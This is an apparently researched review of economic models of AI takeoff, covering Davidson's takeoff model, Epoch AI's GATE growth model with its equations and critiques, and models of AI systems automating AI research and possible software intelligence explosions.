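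Some of the model's results depend on choices that a user can't see in the playground. For example, the code sets the requirement for easy tasks by extending the gap downwards. With the best-guess values, AI needs about 10³⁰·⁶ effective FLOP to do 5% of tasks. If the hardest tasks are a thousand times harder but the requirement for 20% of tasks is unchanged, the requirement for 5% falls to about 10²⁹·⁵, and wake-up comes roughly two and a half years earlier.

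Assuming that the hardest tasks are harder also makes the easiest ones easier in the model, which is odd. Davidson defended this by arguing that if tasks are close together in difficulty above the 20% mark, they are probably also close together below it. This is a reasonable default, but it means the model can't represent the view of someone who has changed their mind only about the hardest tasks.

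The claim that a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner has a similar weakness. It holds when a user changes only the gap, but the real causes of a slow takeoff may change several parameters at once. For example, whatever makes the last tasks hard to automate might also make human work harder to replace in research. With a gap of 7 OOMs, stronger bottlenecks in research and no trade between training and thinking time, the model produces a slower takeoff and later AGI.

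Alexander worried more about the choice of numbers. Forecasters whose models have many parameters tend to revise the ones that give strange results, so a model can end up matching what its author's circle already believes, even if the author doesn't mean to deceive anyone. The median of 2043 closely matched opinion at the time. He was less suspicious of the three-year takeoff, because there was no common opinion for it to match and because it sounded extreme.

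### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Cotra's assumptions have held up better than her dates. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander credits her with foreseeing the gains from larger training runs and the AI boom, but judges that a timeline centered on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". He puts the range of current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra had already moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022).

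Davidson's median of 2043 is near the late end of that range. The simulations with the lower training requirement gave a median of about 2034, closer to the middle.

The best-guess scenario put wake-up around 2034, which was clearly too late, because investment surged within a few years of the report. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes a Texas data center that its developer aimed to expand to 1.2 gigawatts by 2026, and one of more than 1.5 gigawatts that Meta expected to finish in 2029 or 2030. The largest AI supercomputer at the time used about 0.3 gigawatts.

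In the model, such an early surge brings AGI closer but probably makes takeoff slower. Before takeoff begins, developers use up the easy gains from moving more of the world's chips into one training run, and those gains drive most of the takeoffs shorter than a year. Davidson estimated in 2023 that the share of chips in the largest run could still grow by 3 to 4 orders of magnitude, but that only 1 to 2 would be left by 2030. After that, growth depends more on new construction, and Epoch AI estimates that even a major upgrade of a chip factory takes about two years.

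Davidson's prediction of a three-year takeoff is still untested. Nobody can directly measure what share of cognitive tasks AI could readily automate, so it is hard to tell when the takeoff starts. Economic growth is easier to measure but a poor substitute. Ten years before full automation in the simulations, world output is growing at a rate that would double it in about 21 years. Five years before, the doubling time is 8 years. Growth of about 3% in 2026 is close to the first rate. But the model leaves out delays in using AI, so growth could stay near 3% until much closer to full automation.

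The missed wake-up date also shows how much the model depended on an assumption about investors. Davidson had explained that he assumed spending would speed up once enough people noticed what AI could do, rather than deriving investment from anyone's incentives. He added that Epoch AI was working on a model that would calculate how much it pays to invest.

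## Epoch AI's GATE model, 2025

In March 2025 Epoch AI released GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a model that calculates the optimal level of investment in AI. Davidson had set investment by assumption, but in GATE it is chosen by a decision-maker who foresees all the consequences. With the default settings, this decision-maker immediately puts about a quarter of world output into AI.

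Epoch AI's 2025 post introducing GATE describes a model with three parts. The first models how investment produces chips and better algorithms. The second determines which tasks AI can do and how much computation each one takes. The third is a growth model in which AI systems work alongside people and some of the output pays for more AI.

Epoch AI calls GATE an integrated assessment model, a term from climate economics for models that link the economy to the climate. In those models, production causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming damages production. GATE links the economy to AI development in a similar feedback loop, but one that speeds up growth instead of slowing it.

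GATE does not define when takeoff starts or ends. The closest equivalent is the period in which the share of tasks that AI can do rises from an initial 10% to 100%. These tasks cover all paid work, including physical work, whereas Davidson counted only cognitive tasks.

### From investment to effective compute

The decision-maker can spend money on chips, on research into better chips, or on research into better software. Both kinds of research follow the ideas production function, with dollars in place of researchers. For hardware efficiency H, the computation that a dollar of chips performs in a year, the growth rate is

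(dH/dt)/H = θ·I^λ·H^(−β)·Λ

I is research spending and θ is a constant. The last factor, Λ, accounts for physical limits. It is proportional to the number of orders of magnitude left between H and its ceiling, and falls from 1 to 0 as H approaches that ceiling. The equation for software has the same form.

| Default setting | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency at the start of 2025 | 27.5% a year | 70% a year |
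| Research spending at the start of 2025 | $100 billion a year | $5 billion a year |
| Returns to research (r) | 5.2 | 1.25 |
| λ | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Highest possible efficiency compared with 2025 | 100,000 times | 10,000 times |

With λ at 0.14, ten times as much research spending speeds up progress by only 38%. Epoch AI got this value by taking an estimate of 0.4 for researchers working on the chess program Stockfish and multiplying it by 0.35, because extra spending partly raises prices. The software ceiling is mostly a guess, and Epoch AI considers anything from 100 to a trillion times plausible.

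Buying many chips quickly is expensive, because it takes about two years to build a chip factory and the supply chain is hard to expand. Suppose the new chips in one year amount to x times the stock already in use. With the default settings, they cost

((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) / (8x)

times their normal price. About 30% of chips wear out each year, and replacing them (x = 0.3) costs 2.3 times the normal price. Adding as many chips as the world already has costs 10 times the normal price, and adding three times as many costs 100 times.

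Better hardware raises effective compute only through the chips that people buy afterward, while better software makes every existing chip more useful. Because computers produce heat, Epoch AI caps physical computation at 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, the most that efficient chips could do with 1% of the energy that the earth radiates.

### Which tasks AI can do, and at what cost

The decision-maker divides effective compute between training AI and running it. Training determines which tasks AI can do. If C is the effective compute of the largest training run, then between the two thresholds the share of tasks that AI can do is

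f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − 30.6) / (36.5 − 30.6)

with logarithms to base 10. Below 10^30.6 operations, the share stays at 10%. Each further order of magnitude adds about 15 percentage points, until AI can do everything at 10^36.5.

The upper threshold comes from Cotra's Bio Anchors report. For the lower one, Epoch AI assumed that AI would start to automate more of the economy after roughly another decade of growth in computation. Going from 20% of tasks to 100% takes 5.3 orders of magnitude in GATE, compared with 4 in Davidson's best guess, so GATE's faster takeoff doesn't come from a smaller gap between the thresholds.

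AI can also make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer. In GATE, using 100 times as much computation at run time has the same effect as using 10 times as much in training, up to a limit of 100,000 times as much at run time. At that limit, this replaces 2.5 orders of magnitude of training computation, so a training run of 10³⁴ operations is enough for full automation. If software reached its ceiling, the run would need only 10³⁰ physical operations, which is 100 times the number Epoch AI assumes were available for running AI in a year at the start of 2025.

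The compute needed to run AI depends on the task. Let i be a task's position on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). Once AI has had enough training for a task, replacing one worker takes 10^(15 + 9i) operations a year. Epoch AI based the lowest value on early programs for reading printed characters and the highest on the human brain, with an allowance for the brain's efficiency. The compute available at the start of 2025, about 10²⁸ operations a year, could run 10 trillion "digital workers" on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest, even if AI could already do it. If a task requires a training run ten times larger than the largest so far, running AI on it takes 100 times as many operations.

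Training therefore adds new tasks to the range that AI can do and reduces the compute needed to perform the most recently added ones. But compute used for training can't run digital workers at the same time.

### From digital workers to output

On tasks that AI can do, people and digital workers are perfect substitutes, so the labor on such a task is simply the number of both. On other tasks, only people count. A CES function combines all the tasks into effective labor T:

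T = (∫ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Here Tᵢ is the labor on task i, and the integral adds up all tasks from 0 to 1. Output is then

Y = A·T^0.65·K^0.35

where K is ordinary capital. Users can add a fixed input such as land, but the default leaves it out. A, the level of all technology other than AI, stays constant.

The default ρ is −0.65, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. Epoch AI chose this elasticity from the middle of published estimates that range from 0.45 to 0.87. Those estimates measure substitution between capital and labor, so they are only indirect evidence about substitution between tasks. Using Jones and Tonetti's figure of 0.3, which also describes capital and labor, makes a large difference.

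The next table shows the factor by which effective labor could rise, relative to an economy without automation, if there were unlimited digital workers for every task AI can do. Output rises by the same factor once investment in ordinary capital has caught up.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Default elasticity, workers change tasks freely | Default elasticity, workers can't change tasks | Elasticity of 0.3, workers change tasks freely | Elasticity of 0.3, workers can't change tasks |
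|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 59 | 12 | 10 | 2 |

By default, people whose tasks AI takes over move freely to the remaining tasks, so the second column applies, and automating half of all tasks raises output almost sixfold. In the last column, automating 80% of tasks only doubles output.

Some of the extra output pays for more chips and research, which increase effective compute. AI can then take over more tasks, and the cycle repeats.

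### Investment by foresight

Each year, the decision-maker divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and the two kinds of research. Economists call such a figure a social planner. The planner chooses the path that gives a typical household the highest welfare over time:

∫ e^(−(d − n)·t) · (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) dt

In this formula, c is consumption per person, n is population growth (0.25% a year) and d is the rate at which people discount the future (5% a year). The parameter η, with a default of 1.45, sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At that default, an extra dollar is worth about 37% as much to someone twice as rich. If an investment pays off when people are ten times richer, each dollar of consumption given up today has to return more than $28 to be worthwhile, even before discounting.

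This should make the planner reluctant to invest, since the people who benefit will be very rich, but the return is so large that the planner invests anyway. By default, the planner knows from the start that AI will be able to do every task and exactly how much computation that will take. Spending now makes full automation happen sooner, and everyone afterwards is richer.

A computer searches for the planner's best path because no formula gives it directly. The search starts with a guess for every year's decisions and keeps adjusting them as long as welfare rises.

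GATE's planner invests based on what AI will be able to do, whereas investors in Davidson's model respond to what it can already do, so investment in GATE can surge without any earlier success. A social planner is an unusual way to forecast private investment, but economists commonly justify it on the grounds that, in competitive markets with no spillovers, investors who know as much as the planner would make the same choices.

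### The default path

*AI and explosive growth redux*, a June 2025 essay by the economist Andrei Potlogea and the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho, describes results from GATE, which both helped develop. In the model, the best investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of gross world product. World output then grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered "far too aggressive to be plausible".

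Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. It exceeds 30%, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, once AI can do between 50% and 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had expected bottlenecks to restrain growth until much later. The default elasticity and the free movement of workers (see the table above) partly explain their surprise, because they make the bottlenecks mild.

The launch post gives a wider range of results, with growth during automation at 2 to 20 times the historical 3%, or about 6% to 60% a year. Even with modest returns to research, the simulated world accumulates enough effective compute within two decades to automate most tasks. The model assumes that enough computation can eventually automate any task, so its results are not evidence that full automation is possible.

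As Davidson had argued in 2021, explosive growth could last for a while without full automation. If AI could automate at most 80% of tasks, the 59-fold rise in the table would take almost 16 years at 30% growth a year.

### Spillovers, doubts and workers who can't move

Epoch AI built three optional add-ons to make the model less extreme. One accounts for research also benefiting companies that didn't pay for it. The user sets a "wedge", and the model divides research spending by it. When Potlogea and Ho set the wedge to 10, the model's projected investment for 2025 hardly changed.

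The low λ probably explains the small effect. With λ at 0.14, losing nine tenths of the effective research spending slows research by only 28%. The wedge also doesn't apply to spending on chips, although a company that builds a data center may not capture most of the benefits either. The small effect is therefore weak evidence that spillovers don't matter.

Another add-on makes the planner uncertain about how many tasks AI will eventually be able to do. Potlogea and Ho gave equal odds to AI stopping at 30% of tasks and to full automation. Together with the wedge, this uncertainty lowered investment in 2025 from 24% of output to about 15%. Once AI passes 30%, the planner becomes certain of full automation. In the model, the most optimistic possibility is always true, so the planner's doubts can only delay automation.

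The remaining add-on stops workers from changing tasks. This is as unrealistic as letting them move freely, but Epoch AI includes both extremes to show how much worker movement matters.

With all three add-ons switched on, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, similar to the fastest growth East Asian economies achieved in the twentieth century. Growth still exceeds 30% a year around full automation, so the add-ons change the early part of the path much more than the end. We would expect this from the production function, because human bottlenecks disappear when no task needs a human.

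### What the model implies for wages

GATE calculates output and consumption but not wages, though its production function implies a path for wages if markets are competitive. As long as some tasks need people and digital workers are plentiful on the rest, wages rise as fast as output per person. In the default case, automating half of all tasks could eventually raise wages almost sixfold.

At full automation, the wage can't exceed the cost of a digital worker, as in Hanson's model. At the start of 2025, the chips needed to replace one worker on the hardest task would have cost about $1 million at normal prices. If hardware and software both reached their ceilings, the chips would cost a tenth of a cent.

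Workers who can't change tasks face this limit as soon as AI can do their task. Those whose tasks are automated last earn more and more until that happens. The add-on for labor frictions therefore makes wages far more unequal, even though it slows growth.

The eventual fall in wages is the less reliable part of this path. Epoch AI warns that GATE probably makes poor predictions close to full automation and afterwards. For example, the planner then stops training AI, because the model contains no tasks that people can't do.

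### The gap between the model and actual spending

Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centers was roughly $200 billion in 2024. The model's planner spends $25 trillion in 2025, 125 times as much. Potlogea and Ho compare the planner's spending with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to Stargate, one of the largest data center projects. Even $1 trillion of global AI spending in 2026 would be only 4% of the model's 2025 figure.

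Growth has not followed the model's path either. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centers had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. This figure is low partly because much of the money goes to imported equipment, which a global model would count as output. But the IMF's forecast of 3.4% world growth in 2027 is also far below the model's 23%.

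GATE's prediction that the world would invest on a huge scale has so far failed. Its prediction of fast growth depends on that investment, so the missing growth isn't a separate failure of the model.

Potlogea and Ho list several possible reasons. Companies may expect to capture only a small part of the benefits. They may fear regulation or special taxes on AI profits, or doubt that robots will be able to do physical work cheaply. Investors may also be too cautious because they dislike unfamiliar risks or follow each other. The model may also be wrong in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho can't identify the main reason, but conclude that the result is at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

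Epoch AI's argument starts from the roughly $50 trillion a year that the world pays workers. If AI owners captured half of that for one year, they would recoup a $25 trillion investment. This could motivate a private investor, but it doesn't explain the planner's choice, because moving wages from workers to AI owners doesn't make society richer. The planner invests because digital workers add to total output.

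The model's equations also make the figure less impressive. In a year when the world adds as many chips as it already has, spending 100 times as much would buy only about four times as many chips. Most of the extra money pays for rushing. A planner who is certain of the outcome accepts this, but an investor with ordinary doubts could reasonably wait two years for new factories and pay much less.

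The gap therefore counts mainly against GATE as a description of how people decide to invest. It doesn't show whether investors are right. They may be missing an enormous opportunity, or they may have good reasons to doubt that it is as large or as certain as the planner believes. One way to learn more would be to find the beliefs that would make the planner spend as much as investors do, and then judge whether those beliefs are reasonable.

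Epoch AI has yet to fit the model to actual spending in this way. Epoch AI (2026), the institute's report on its work in 2025, still gives investment of over a fifth of yearly output as a main result and lists calibration with real-world data as further work. Potlogea and Ho had worried that if they kept adding bottlenecks, they would force the model to produce the result they wanted. That is a danger when the target is a growth rate that seems sensible. Actual spending would be a better target because it doesn't depend on what they find plausible.

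### Dynamics instead of forecasts

In a guide to the model, Epoch AI writes that GATE's results are conditional on its equations and parameters and are not Epoch's own forecasts. It considers them more useful for understanding how investment, automation and growth interact than for predicting numbers. In the launch post, Epoch attributes the unrealistic early investment partly to the assumption that AI without a body can replace human labor at every task.

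Ege Erdil, who started the GATE project, and Tamay Besiroglu, who coordinated it, expected something different from the model's default path. They left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that human-level AI was still about three decades away.

Epoch AI released the model with an online playground that let users change the settings and compare scenarios. The results were harder to trust than those of Davidson's playground, because with unusual settings the computer's search for the best path could stop at a poor one. Epoch AI advised users to change a surprising setting slightly and check whether the result jumped. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls the solution method "clunky" and notes that the add-ons can make the model, which already has more than forty parameters, especially unstable to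 simulate.

That essay also describes an attempt to rebuild the playground from the published equations using Claude Code, an AI coding tool. The copy worked as a website, but it predicted much less growth than the original. An outsider would have had trouble telling which version was right.

### Economists' reviews

Epoch AI asked outsiders to comment on the model. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub called it "an impressive achievement" and thought it could appear in a leading economics journal. He particularly liked the distinction between software, which improves all existing chips, and hardware, which improves only new ones. This difference matters for the timing of investment, and he knew of no earlier economic model that included it.

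Golub's most important criticism is that GATE holds ρ constant while AI changes completely. He expected the relationship between people and AI to change too. An AI system that does routine work makes an experienced professional more valuable, but a later system might supervise or replace that professional. Letting ρ change over time, or differ between parts of the economy, could alter even the general pattern of the results. Potlogea and Ho tried different constant values, but this doesn't answer the objection.

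He also questioned the term "digital workers". An AI system that answers a question exists only while it runs, so people accumulate algorithms and chips rather than workers. This doesn't change the equations, but it makes clear that the fast growth depends on how quickly people can build chips and improve algorithms.

Golub wanted to see how taxes and subsidies would change the path. He pointed out that AI research has useful side effects but also harmful ones, such as a greater risk of losing control of weapons. Companies ignore both, so it isn't obvious that they invest too little. Potlogea and Ho accept that these harms should be weighed against their conclusion about investment, but GATE doesn't include them. A planner who counted them might spend much less.

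Two other economists, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, discussed the model in the Empiricrafting podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Both put the chance of 23% world growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Fradkin doubted that housing, medicine and politics could change that fast. Benzell added that output would have to rise by a similar amount on average across the whole economy, an average that includes miners who dig ore by hand.

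They objected most to the rule that turns compute into automation, which everything else depends on. Benzell saw little justification for its shape and didn't know where the starting share of 10% came from. The documentation explains that 10% makes spending on running AI the same share of world output in the model as in reality. There is no comparable evidence for the straight line between the two thresholds.

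Benzell also found it odd to use one elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, since nobody knows how well trimming hedges substitutes for driving a bus. Fradkin added that AI sometimes automates tasks that people would not otherwise have done. AI produced the transcript of their own podcast, for example, but without AI they would probably have had no transcript. Automating such a task frees hardly any labor for other work, so a count of automated tasks can overstate the gain.

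### Objections that the model is too cautious

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, by contrast, thought the most likely takeoff was faster than the one produced by even the most aggressive preset in GATE's playground, which was based on 95th-percentile values. In his review, which took about three hours, he thought GATE described the loop from AI revenue to new chip factories better than earlier models did. But he found it hard to tell what else it added to Davidson's work, or which of its many details affected the results.

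His main objection was that GATE in effect leaves out AI systems that are faster or more capable than people. Such systems might speed up research enormously or find quicker ways to make chips. He also noted that the model includes no computing power for research experiments, although he thought AI companies used more for experiments than for training or serving customers.

In their essay, Potlogea and Ho answered critics who found GATE too aggressive and others who found it too cautious. They cited the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise US GDP by less than 2% over ten years, as an example of a skeptic. They concluded that nobody should be very confident either way, because the critics disagreed with each other and growth sped up in most of their own simulations. For example, they considered it overconfident to put the probability of growth above 30% a year by the end of the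 century below 1% or above 99%.

Skeptics mostly say that AI will spread through the economy more slowly than in GATE, while Greenblatt says that AI research will go faster. Both could be right, so the criticisms don't show that the model's errors cancel out. AI could then become extremely capable while the economy grew at nearly its usual pace, a combination that GATE can't produce.

Money is the only input to research in GATE, so AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer, which allows the planner to spend more. With λ at 0.14, making software progress ten times as fast would take about 14 million times as much spending. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that rapid self-improvement of AI software would require the whole economy to grow at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000% a year. Studying that possibility requires a model in which AI systems do the research themselves.

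## Models of AI systems doing AI research, 2024–2026

Davidson's 2023 framework and GATE simulate a whole economy, but many later models study a single feedback loop, in which AI systems improve AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed. This loop has become less hypothetical as AI companies automate their own work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. AI systems did 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August.

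AI systems that do research could speed up AI progress through three loops, which differ mainly in how long each round takes:

- software: AI systems find better algorithms, data and training methods. Developers can put an improved system to work almost immediately, though training a new one from scratch can take three months or more.
- chip design: AI systems design chips that do more computation per dollar. The benefit comes only after factories have made the new chips, which can take years.
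- chip production: AI systems and robots build more factories and more chips. At present a factory takes about two years to build.

If the software feedback loop can keep accelerating on existing chips, slow chip production would not protect against a sudden takeoff. Neither would most proposals for governing AI, because they rely on tracking hardware.

### Starting from full automation

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson wrote *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) for Forethought, a research organization that Davidson had joined. They start from AI that can do every task in AI research and development, hold hardware fixed from then on, and ask whether software progress speeds up or fizzles out.

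Full automation would greatly enlarge the research workforce, because the chips that train an AI system can run many copies of it. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens, or word fragments, a day, and an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person one working day. From these figures, Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million human researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower.

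This assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would need no more computing power to run than today's systems. Eth and Davidson warn that the first ones might have to run for thousands of seconds to match one second of expert thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. They expect this running time to fall quickly, and guess that software efficiency would soon double every month or two instead of every six months.

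In a toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. After that doubling, the same chips can run two researchers, then four after the next, and so on. The outcome depends on how quickly the number of papers needed for each doubling rises.

| Doubling | Papers needed, tripling each time | Months taken | Papers needed, rising by half each time | Months taken |
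|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

In the last column, all the later doublings fit into eight months. If the number of papers exactly doubled each time, every doubling would take two months. This case is the threshold, r = 1, where r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles.

Progress can be fast for a while even below the threshold. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in just under a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and efficiency in the equation reaches infinity after 81 days.

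### How large is r?

Before AI does any research, researchers can estimate r by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of human research effort. For example, Eth and Davidson note that algorithms of all kinds typically became 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives a rough estimate of 4 for r.

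Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho had made more careful estimates in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by fitting the ideas production function to data from several fields. Their central values were:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Programs that test whether a logical formula can be true | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
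| Linear programming, a kind of optimization | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Computer vision is the closest of these to the AI systems that might automate research, and its estimates range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson adjusted the estimates for factors that the data leave out. Better prompting and tool use might double r, and so might gains in capability that don't show up as efficiency. This gave them a best guess of 1 to 4, which they then lowered to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware would no longer be growing. The adjustments are judgments, and each is large enough to move r across the threshold.

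Newer estimates of r by Ho and Parker Whitfill, which Chan and colleagues use, have central values of 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. These estimates make an r above 1 more likely than not, but only the third interval excludes a fizzle (r below 1).

Chan and colleagues also calculate how fast progress would accelerate. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the previous one. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months.

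This result depends on a λ of 1.40, which is surprising because λ is supposed to capture how researchers duplicate each other's work. At that value, twice as many researchers produce 2.6 times as much research in a year. With the λ of 0.7 that Davidson used in his 2023 model and the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 32 months.

Counting researchers is also difficult. Ho and Whitfill count the people who have published papers in a field. If some of the field's progress comes from neighboring fields that are growing at a different rate, the estimate of r will be wrong, either too high or too low.

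### How quick and how big

An r above 1 doesn't determine how much progress there will be before the acceleration ends. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) adds an initial jump in speed and a ceiling on software efficiency. With S for software, L for the research labor that AI supplies and C for the chips that run experiments, its equations are

dS/dt = a·R^λ·S^(1−β)

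R = L^α·C^(1−α)

Research input R combines labor L and chips C with an elasticity of substitution of 1 and a weight of α on labor. Because L grows in proportion to S while C stays fixed, r falls from λ/β to α·λ/β. The model also lowers r by a fixed amount with each doubling of S, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling.

Three parameters drive the results:

| Parameter | Range | How Forethought chose it |
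|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times, median 8 | Surveys of AI researchers, estimates of specific gains, a simple model |
| r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | Historical data, adjusted for fixed chips and for AI getting smarter |
| Distance to the ceiling | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (OOMs) | Comparison with human learning, plus guesses about further gains |

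To estimate the initial speed-up, Forethought assumed that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher and that each thinks 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labor by 900. Five AI researchers estimated how much faster overall AI progress would become, and their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with an average of 5. When they estimated each source of speed-up separately, the average rose to 14. Forethought doubled these figures to get the speed-up for software, because it assumed that software accounts for half of AI progress.

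The ceiling is the least certain parameter. Forethought estimates that an AI system trained with 10²⁸ FLOP could become about 10,000 times (4 orders of magnitude) more efficient before it learned as efficiently as a person. The other 2 to 12 orders of magnitude would have to come from learning methods and data better than those available to humans.

Forethought ran a Monte Carlo analysis over these ranges. The table shows the chance of compressing several years of AI progress into a shorter period. A year of progress is the amount that better software and more computing power together have recently produced in a year.

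| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Forethought considers 30 years of progress in one year out of reach without a major new approach to AI. Bostrom was less cautious and thought AI could plausibly go from human level to superintelligence within days or weeks. Erdil and Matthew Barnett were more cautious than Forethought and doubted that an intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of software progress.

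The one-year results mostly reflect the assumed initial speed-up. Because software must also supply the progress that normally comes from hardware, fitting three years of progress into one requires software to improve at six times its usual pace, and fitting in ten years requires 20 times. The initial speed-up is drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale from 2 to 32, so it exceeds 6 in 60% of cases and 20 in 17%. In the simulations, one-year progress reached three years' worth in 57% of runs and ten years' worth in 18%, so the effects of the feedback loop and the ceiling seem to roughly cancel out.

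The median values suggest why. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, r falls below 1 after a sixth of the distance, when software is about 70 times as efficient as at the start, and progress then slows. A forecast of three years of progress in one therefore depends more on what a few researchers expect from a 900-fold increase in labor, which nobody has experienced, than on the measured values of r. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the exact numbers.

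### Could a shortage of chips stop the loop?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments and similar work. Millions more AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

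According to figures in the same paper, staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.5-fold a year and their stock of chips grew 3.3-fold. If staff account for a third of research costs and chips for the rest, total research input grew about threefold a year. Estimates of software progress across all parts of AI development combined range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. These figures give an r between 1.1 and 2.1 if both inputs grow. If only labor grows, and its weight α equals its one-third share of costs, r falls to between 0.4 and 0.7 and the loop dies out.

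Even this calculation uses an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labor and chips. If the elasticity is lower, chips limit research more, and beyond some point extra labor adds almost nothing.

Growing computing power may also have made past software progress look easier than it was. Chan and colleagues point out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves a lot of computation in large systems but relatively little in small ones. One study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that the efficiency of early-stage training rose 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If the number of chips were fixed, researchers could no longer rely on finding easy improvements each time they moved to a new scale.

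The main reply is that better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs. If an algorithm halves the computation needed to train a given model, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that kind. In the equations above, S·C then replaces C, so both inputs grow with S and the higher range of 1.1 to 2.1 applies.

This reply fails if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Suppose an idea is worth testing only on a model a tenth as large as the best one. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, but they also let developers train a larger best model, so the experiments have to grow too. The number of useful experiments stays the same. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible in this case.

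Eth and Davidson argue that researchers can learn a lot about large models from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI systems doing research could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop failed runs early and concentrate on methods that need few chips, such as prompting.

The GPT-4 example is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck. But predicting how a known method will behave at a larger scale is easier than finding out which new method will work at that scale. Attempts to measure how well labor substitutes for experiments have been inconclusive, so it is still unclear which range of r applies.

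Training time is a separate limit, because a new model can take months to train even when researchers know what to build. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain could make training three times as fast and still leave a tenfold gain for building a better model. If every run is shorter than the last, training time delays an explosion but doesn't prevent it. Forethought tested a version of its model with this tradeoff and reached the same general conclusions.

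### A network of research sectors

The dispute over chips is about what happens if their number and quality stay fixed. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption. They model a network of research sectors, such as software and hardware, in which progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. By "explosive" they mean superexponential growth, not Davidson's earlier threshold of 30% a year.

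Their condition extends the rule for a single technology, where growth is superexponential if the feedback exponent m is above 1. With several technologies, every pair has a feedback strength, such as the percentage by which hardware research speeds up when software improves by 1%. These numbers form a matrix, and its largest eigenvalue measures how strongly the whole network reinforces itself. Growth is superexponential if this eigenvalue is above 1.

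A simplified case with two sectors shows what the condition implies. Let S be software efficiency and H the performance of each chip, with a fixed number of chips. The number of AI researchers is then proportional to S·H. If AI does a share f of the research in each sector and the elasticity of substitution is 1,

dS/dt = (S·H)^(λ·f_S)·S^(1−β_S)

dH/dt = (S·H)^(λ·f_H)·H^(1−β_H)

apart from constants. The largest eigenvalue is above 1 exactly when

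f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H > 1

The returns to software and hardware research add together, each weighted by the share of that research AI does. Suppose r is 0.8 for software, so that growth would slow even if AI did all software research but no hardware research. Davidson estimates an r of about 5 for AI chips. If AI also does 5% of hardware research, the sum is 0.8 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.05, which is above 1, so growth is superexponential.

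Davidson and colleagues find something similar in a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of research in other sectors produces a mathematical singularity within six years. The two-sector example helps explain why so little automation outside software can be enough to produce a singularity, but it doesn't explain why one would arrive within six years. A sum barely above 1 can mean a very distant singularity, and new chip designs would have to wait for factories.

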